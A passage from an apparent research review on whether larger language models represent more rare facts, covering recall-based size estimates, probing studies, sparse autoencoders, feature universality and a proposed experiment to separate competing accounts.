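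Counting refusals as wrong answers makes cautious models look smaller. Penalising wrong answers favours cautious models, and Li found that the choice of penalty could change the estimated sizes of a developer's models two- or threefold. Li decided not to use a penalty after outside readers pointed out how much it affected the estimates.

The same problem limits attempts to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret. Li's formula puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15 trillion, but only a couple of the models used to fit the formula have a trillion or more. Even for models whose size is public, individual estimates can be far off. The formula gives about 490 billion for a Nemotron model with 70 billion parameters, and about 18 billion for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion. Li also left out the models that refused most often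 or that later training had damaged, so the quoted 91% overstates how closely recall follows size in released models generally.

Training data is harder to correct for, because developers seldom publish how often a given fact appeared. Models of different sizes from different companies were trained on different text, and the larger ones often on more of it. Li offers a partial check by comparing models of equal size released at different times. Between September 2023 and June 2026, scores at a given size rose by about 1.6 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li takes this as evidence that better training can't fit more facts into the same number of parameters. But the uncertainty extends to about 4 points a year, as much as a model would gain from being 80% larger, so better data could still have contributed substantially.

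## Probes and sparse autoencoders compared across model sizes

Recall tests can't show whether a model represents a little-known village, so researchers also examine hidden states. They can train a probe for a property chosen in advance, or train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns directions without a preset list of properties. Both methods work best on common features, so it is often unclear whether a small model lacks a rare feature or the method has missed it.

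### Named features in seven Pythia models

Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for over 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They limited each probe to k neurons and lowered k from 256 to 1. A feature that a probe can detect from one neuron has that neuron more or less dedicated to it, while a feature that takes dozens of neurons to detect is spread over many. They scored each probe by F1, which is high only when the probe finds most instances of the feature and gives few false alarms.

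On average, larger models represented features with fewer neurons, but the trend depended on the kind of feature.

| Kind of feature | Change as models grow |
|---|---|
| Programming languages, facts about people such as occupation | Concentrated in fewer neurons, sometimes in one |
| Parts of speech, compound words | Little change |
| Simple properties of the text, such as capitalisation | In some cases, spread over more neurons |

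Gurnee and colleagues suggest two causes. The first, in line with the quantization model, is that even small models have the most useful features, such as parts of speech, while factual features get their own neurons only in larger ones. The second is that larger models may split a broad feature into narrower ones. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting. A probe for capitals would then need more neurons in the larger model. This example is only an illustration, and Gurnee and colleagues leave the study of splitting to future work.

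When a feature gains its own neuron in a larger model, a smaller model may already have represented it across several neurons. In one early layer, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that each respond to the phrase "social security" but also to many unrelated phrases, so none of them identifies it reliably. Their sum, however, separates it almost perfectly from every other phrase observed. The model therefore represents "social security" without a dedicated neuron. If a larger model did dedicate a neuron to the phrase, it would be representing an existing feature more cleanly, as the interference account predicts.

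Larger models also have an advantage because there are more candidates to search. The largest Pythia model tested has about 44 times as many neurons as the smallest, and more layers, and the published scores are for the best layer in each model. The best match for any given property should therefore improve somewhat with size, even if nothing else changes.

The features in this study are too common to reveal much about rare content. Languages, parts of speech and occupations must be near the top of any ranking by importance, even if some of the athletes in the test set are obscure. Probing for rare features is harder because the result depends heavily on which texts are used as negative examples. One neuron seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which are scarce in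 a random sample of text. Similarly, a probe for the village could be detecting any village in the region.

### How much exposure a linear representation needs

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested representations of facts against counts from the training data. Take the sentence "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". Let s be the hidden state for the subject, Miles Davis, in a middle layer, and o the final hidden state, from which the model predicts "trumpet". The computation between them is nonlinear, but for some relations one linear formula approximates it for nearly every subject:

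o ≈ Ws + b

Merullo and colleagues estimated W and b separately for each of 24 relations, such as a country's largest city or a company's chief executive, using eight examples of each. To test each formula, they used it to edit the hidden state of one subject so that the model would give another subject's answer, such as answering "guitar" for Miles Davis. They call the success rate of these edits *causality* and treat a relation that scores above 0.9 as almost perfectly linear.

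They also counted how often each subject and object appeared in the same training sequence. Causality correlated more strongly with this count (r = 0.82) than with the frequency of the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59) alone. This fits the recall results, in which models often identified a famous subject but not its founding year. The table gives the average number of co-occurrences per pair above which causality was consistently high.

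| Model | Parameters | Co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | about 4,000 |

The larger OLMo model needed only a quarter as much exposure as the smaller one. But GPT-J needed twice as much as OLMo-7B despite being almost the same size, so factors other than size can evidently double the threshold. GPT-J was trained on a different corpus, and its counts come from whole documents instead of training sequences. Merullo and colleagues say that three models are too few to draw conclusions about size. The difference between the OLMo models does agree in direction with Gu and colleagues' results on invented biographies, where the measured exponent implies that a model seven times as large can learn facts about nine times as rare.

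The threshold did not depend on the stage of training, which is some evidence against the retention account. A pair with 1,000 co-occurrences by the first checkpoint, at 41 billion tokens, had appeared once every 41 million tokens on average, while a pair that reached 1,000 only at the last checkpoint, at 2 trillion tokens, had appeared once every 2 billion. If models forgot much between occurrences, the widely spaced pairs should have needed a higher count. The test is rough, because the threshold is a line drawn through a scatter of 24 relations, and few of them may lie close to it.

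Models can also recall facts that have no linear formula. With a few examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although causality for that relation was only 44%. Stars had appeared with their constellations about 21 times on average. For foods and their countries of origin, by contrast, causality reached 65% while accuracy was still 42%. The thresholds therefore apply to linear representations and not to knowledge in general. They are also averages over a whole relation, so not every fact necessarily needs 1,000 mentions.

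### How an SAE finds features

A probe can only find what the researcher thought to look for. An SAE instead learns a dictionary of n directions, called latents, from the hidden states alone. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, recommend, an encoder gives every latent a score for each hidden state x, keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero. A decoder then adds up the directions of the active latents:

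x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Here dᵢ is the direction of latent i and zᵢ is its score, which is zero for all but k latents. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise the squared distance between x̂ and x. Researchers then look at the texts on which a latent is active and describe what those texts have in common.

An SAE is trained to reconstruct hidden states, not to improve the language model's predictions. How much a latent reduces reconstruction error depends on how often its feature occurs and how much of the hidden state the feature accounts for. Features therefore have a separate order of importance for the SAE, and rare features are near the bottom.

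The usual remedy for unused latents probably makes this worse. Many latents stop activating during training. Gao and colleagues cite a dictionary trained by Templeton and colleagues (2024) in which only 12 million of 34 million latents stayed in use. To prevent this, Gao and colleagues train "dead" latents to reconstruct whatever the active ones miss, which left only 7% dead in a 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4. But they count a latent as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. The village comes up about once in 100 million tokens, so a latent that had correctly learned it would count as dead about 90% of the time, and training could push it towards some other feature.

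### SAEs on models of different sizes

Gao and colleagues also trained SAEs on a series of models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup but differed in size. With 32 latents active at a time, SAEs trained on larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

This could be because larger models represent more features, but there are other possible reasons. If a larger model has more features active at once, 32 latents will capture less of its hidden state however large the dictionary is. A wider model could also be harder to reconstruct even if it had the same features with less overlap. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the width of the hidden state, and 32 latents are 4% of the dimensions at a width of 768 but less than 1% at 4,096.

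Notes from a talk in January 2025 describe a small experiment that isolates width better. It used four eight-layer models with widths of 128, 256, 512 and 768, and trained an SAE with 24,768 latents on the output of the neurons in each model's sixth layer. For any fixed number of features, the wider models performed better, and the difference grew with the number of features. They also stored more features in total. The toy network of Scherlis and colleagues showed the same combination.

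The same experiment tested whether important features recur at other widths. It measured a latent's importance by its maximum activation over a large dataset, and its presence in another model by the highest correlation between its activations and those of any latent in that model. Importance predicted presence fairly well, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.78 across pairs of widths. This result is expected if narrow and wide models share the most important features.

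Maximum activation is a poor measure of importance because a feature that almost never occurs can activate strongly when it does. Rare latents are also active on very few tokens, so their correlations are noisy and their counterparts are harder to find. According to the notes, SAEs have biases of their own, and four models are a small sample.

The experiment also lacked a comparison between models of the same width. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, using the same data and changing only the random starting weights. The SAEs shared only 30% of their features. SAEs trained on two models of different sizes could therefore have mostly different latents even if the models represented exactly the same features. The overlap varies with the SAE's design, so each comparison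 needs its own baseline.

### Dictionary size and model size

A larger SAE dictionary covers rarer concepts, but this is not evidence that a larger language model represents rarer features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) reports that Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and found that the dictionaries acquired latents for concepts roughly in order of how often those concepts occur. The language model was the same throughout, so this result shows only that the smaller dictionaries had missed features that were already there.

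Michaud and his co-authors derive this order by applying the quantization model's argument to latents instead of quanta. If each feature is either present or absent and takes one latent to reconstruct, the best dictionary of N latents covers the N most frequent features. If the i-th most frequent feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), the remaining error falls as 1/N^α. The result has the same form for large and small language models because it depends only on the features in the hidden states and the number of latents.

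An SAE can also miss rare features even when its dictionary is large enough for all of them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial hidden states of width 100 from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. The most common features were active in about one state in 16 and the rarest in one in 316,000. They trained four designs of SAE on these states, each with 3,200 latents. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth, designed by Gao and colleagues, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

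This was a hard test because the features were as crowded as a trained toy network would allow, given that the formula of Guo and colleagues puts the critical width at about 100 for these numbers. The crowding makes the result more relevant to small language models. If a narrow and a wide model both represent the village, but the narrow one has more interference, an SAE may find the village only in the wide model. More rare latents in a larger model would therefore be compatible with both the interference account and the ranked-list account.

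### Why a count of latents isn't a count of features

Some studies compare models by counting sparse autoencoder latents. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), the number of interpretable features rose from 433 in Qwen2.5-0.5B to 14,022 in Llama-3.1-8B, about 32 times as many for 16 times the parameters. But the four models tested came from two families, and wider models had more latents active per token. The count would be hard to interpret even without these differences.

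A larger dictionary can have more latents for the same hidden states because of *feature splitting*. Where a small dictionary has one latent for sport, a larger one might have a latent for each of several sports. To check for this, researchers can add latents from the larger dictionary to the smaller one. A *novel* latent lowers the reconstruction error because it captures something the smaller dictionary missed. A *reconstruction* latent mostly duplicates what the smaller dictionary already captured, and can replace existing latents. Simply counting latents doesn't distinguish between these two kinds. Even a novel latent is new only relative to the smaller dictionary, and doesn't necessarily represent a new feature in the language model.

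Some features may also need more than one direction. For example, a model might arrange the months of the year in a circle, which takes two dimensions. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points around a circle and found that the error kept falling slightly as dozens of latents divided the circle into shorter and shorter arcs. An SAE could therefore use many latents for one common feature instead of for rare ones.

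How bad this gets depends on how quickly extra latents stop being useful. Suppose that n latents reduce the error on each feature to 1/n^β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary. If β is smaller, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large finds only five times as many features. In one simulation where only the most common feature was curved, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

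It is unclear whether real SAEs behave this way. The slow improvement, with β around 0.05, appeared on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. When the feature's strength also varied, which Michaud and colleagues consider more realistic, the SAEs stopped benefiting after about two latents per dimension. The researchers also found few live latents pointing in nearly the same direction in SAEs for Gemma 2.

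Their estimate of α from Gemma is doubtful, though. They found that activation frequency falls as a power of rank, with an exponent of 0.57 to 0.74, and took this to imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the exponent is 1 + α, so α would be negative, which makes latents less likely to pile up on common features. They also caution that splitting and similar effects could distort the measured frequencies.

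Counting only interpretable latents doesn't solve the problem, because latents can get high interpretability scores even when the SAE has learned little. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models while holding part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. They did this in three ways, and the resulting SAEs scored almost as well as normal ones.

| Measure | Restricted SAEs | Normal SAEs |
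|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting named concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

One of the three kinds was only partly random, because each direction could change as long as its cosine similarity with its starting value stayed at or above 0.8. That leaves a lot of freedom in thousands of dimensions. A direction that starts perpendicular to a feature can still reach an overlap of 0.6 with it, while two random directions at this width typically overlap by about 0.02. The results show that a high score is weak evidence that a latent corresponds to a feature of the model, but they don't show that SAE latents are meaningless.

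Explanations of latents can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" scores well because it covers every case in which the feature is active, though it also covers many in which it isn't. They say this problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, where latents are rarer and more specific. Those latents matter most for comparing rare features.

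### What SAEs leave out

The part of the hidden state that an SAE fails to reconstruct may contain much of what distinguishes a large model from a small one. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's hidden states with the output of their 16-million-latent SAE, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Yet the reconstruction error was small by a common measure, on which the SAE scored 98.2%. This measure compares the increase in loss with the increase caused by erasing the hidden state.

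If a larger model's advantage consists mostly of many rare features, they could all be in this remainder, which researchers sometimes call "dark matter". It might consist of very rare features, structures that a sum of a few directions can't represent, or noise. Gao and colleagues found that they could fit their error curves better by including a constant term for error that remains however large the dictionary is, and they suggest unstructured noise as one explanation. Comparing only the latents that an SAE found can't show which of these explanations is right.

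### Do different models have the same features?

The ranked-list and interference accounts both assume that models share many features. The best recent evidence on *universality*, the extent to which separately trained models represent the same features, comes from models of similar size.

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary for four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model had its own encoder and decoder, so a latent could represent the same thing in every model while pointing in a different direction in each. The shared dictionary explained 80% of the variance on average, compared with 83% for separate dictionaries. Its latents' activations also correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as those of the best-matched latents in separate dictionaries.

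Some of this agreement is due to the training method, which rewards latents chosen for one model if they also reconstruct the hidden states of the others. But it would be hard to reconstruct all four models' hidden states this well with one set of latents if the models had little in common. The result also shows that poor matches between separately trained SAEs need not be due to differences between the language models. Ognev and colleagues claim only that these four models can share a dictionary. About a fifth of the variance remains unexplained, and some of it could come from features that only one of the models has.

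Agreement on individual features is weaker. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) used a dictionary of 32,768 latents shared by models from four families. For 590 of these latents, it compared the inputs that activated each one most strongly in different models. The median overlap (inputs on both lists divided by inputs on either) was 0.57, so two lists of equal length would share about 73% of their inputs. The 590 latents are less than 2% of the dictionary, so the figure may not hold for rare latents.

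An SAE that must share every latent between two models has little room for features found in only one of them, so looking for differences requires another design. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a dictionary with three sections, one for shared features and one for the features exclusive to each model. With 5% of latents reserved for exclusive features, the paper found a feature for alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives only in a Qwen model and one for American exceptionalism only in a Llama model. The same design could compare two sizes of one model family, but training would probably fill the reserved sections even if the two models had identical features.

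### A comparison that would separate the accounts

A better experiment would start with language models that differ only in width, with the same depth and the same training text in the same order. It would include at least two models of each width, with different random starting weights, and the differences between them would provide the baseline that existing comparisons lack. The learning rate would need separate tuning at each width, so that poor training isn't mistaken for a lack of capacity.

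The researchers would also need a list of features before training any SAEs. It could contain a few thousand real places and people whose frequencies in the training text cover several orders of magnitude, along with invented ones added to that text at known rates and intervals. For each, the test texts should include close alternatives, such as other villages in the same region, and made-up names with similar spelling. A model can recognise a village's name as a string of tokens without having learned anything about the village, so a probe that only detects the name is little evidence that it has. It would be better to probe for a fact that the name doesn't reveal, such as which river runs through the village.

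Both linear and nonlinear probes are necessary, since a linear probe can miss a feature stored in superposition. Averaging the readings over 100 texts would reduce random interference tenfold and make a faint feature easier to detect. Repeating the measurement at many points during training would show whether the feature fades. The table gives each account's prediction for a feature that the wide model represents and the narrow one seems to lack.

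| Account | Nonlinear probe on the narrow model | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list | No better for the village than for a made-up name | No lasting trace at any point |
| Interference | Better than for a made-up name, with errors where overlapping features are active | Roughly stable once learned |
| Retention | Good soon after a mention in training | Fades before the next mention |

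A successful probe still wouldn't show that the model uses the feature. Shi and colleagues place probing near the bottom of a scale of claims about features, because stronger claims require changing the feature and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour. Huang and colleagues did this for token order in their invented comparison task. For the village, the researchers could replace its representation with another village's and check whether the model's prediction for the river changes to match.

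The researchers could then use SAEs to search for features that aren't on the list. They would train a shared dictionary for each pair of models, with a section exclusive to each model, and use pairs of equal width to measure how many latents end up in those sections by chance. They would repeat this with several dictionary sizes and several numbers of active latents, since a result that held for only one setting might come from the SAE rather than the models. They would report the proportion of listed features that each dictionary recovered at each frequency, rather than the number of latents. They would also run each model on its reconstructed hidden states and measure the loss on texts about rare subjects, which would show how much of the relevant information the SAE had left out.
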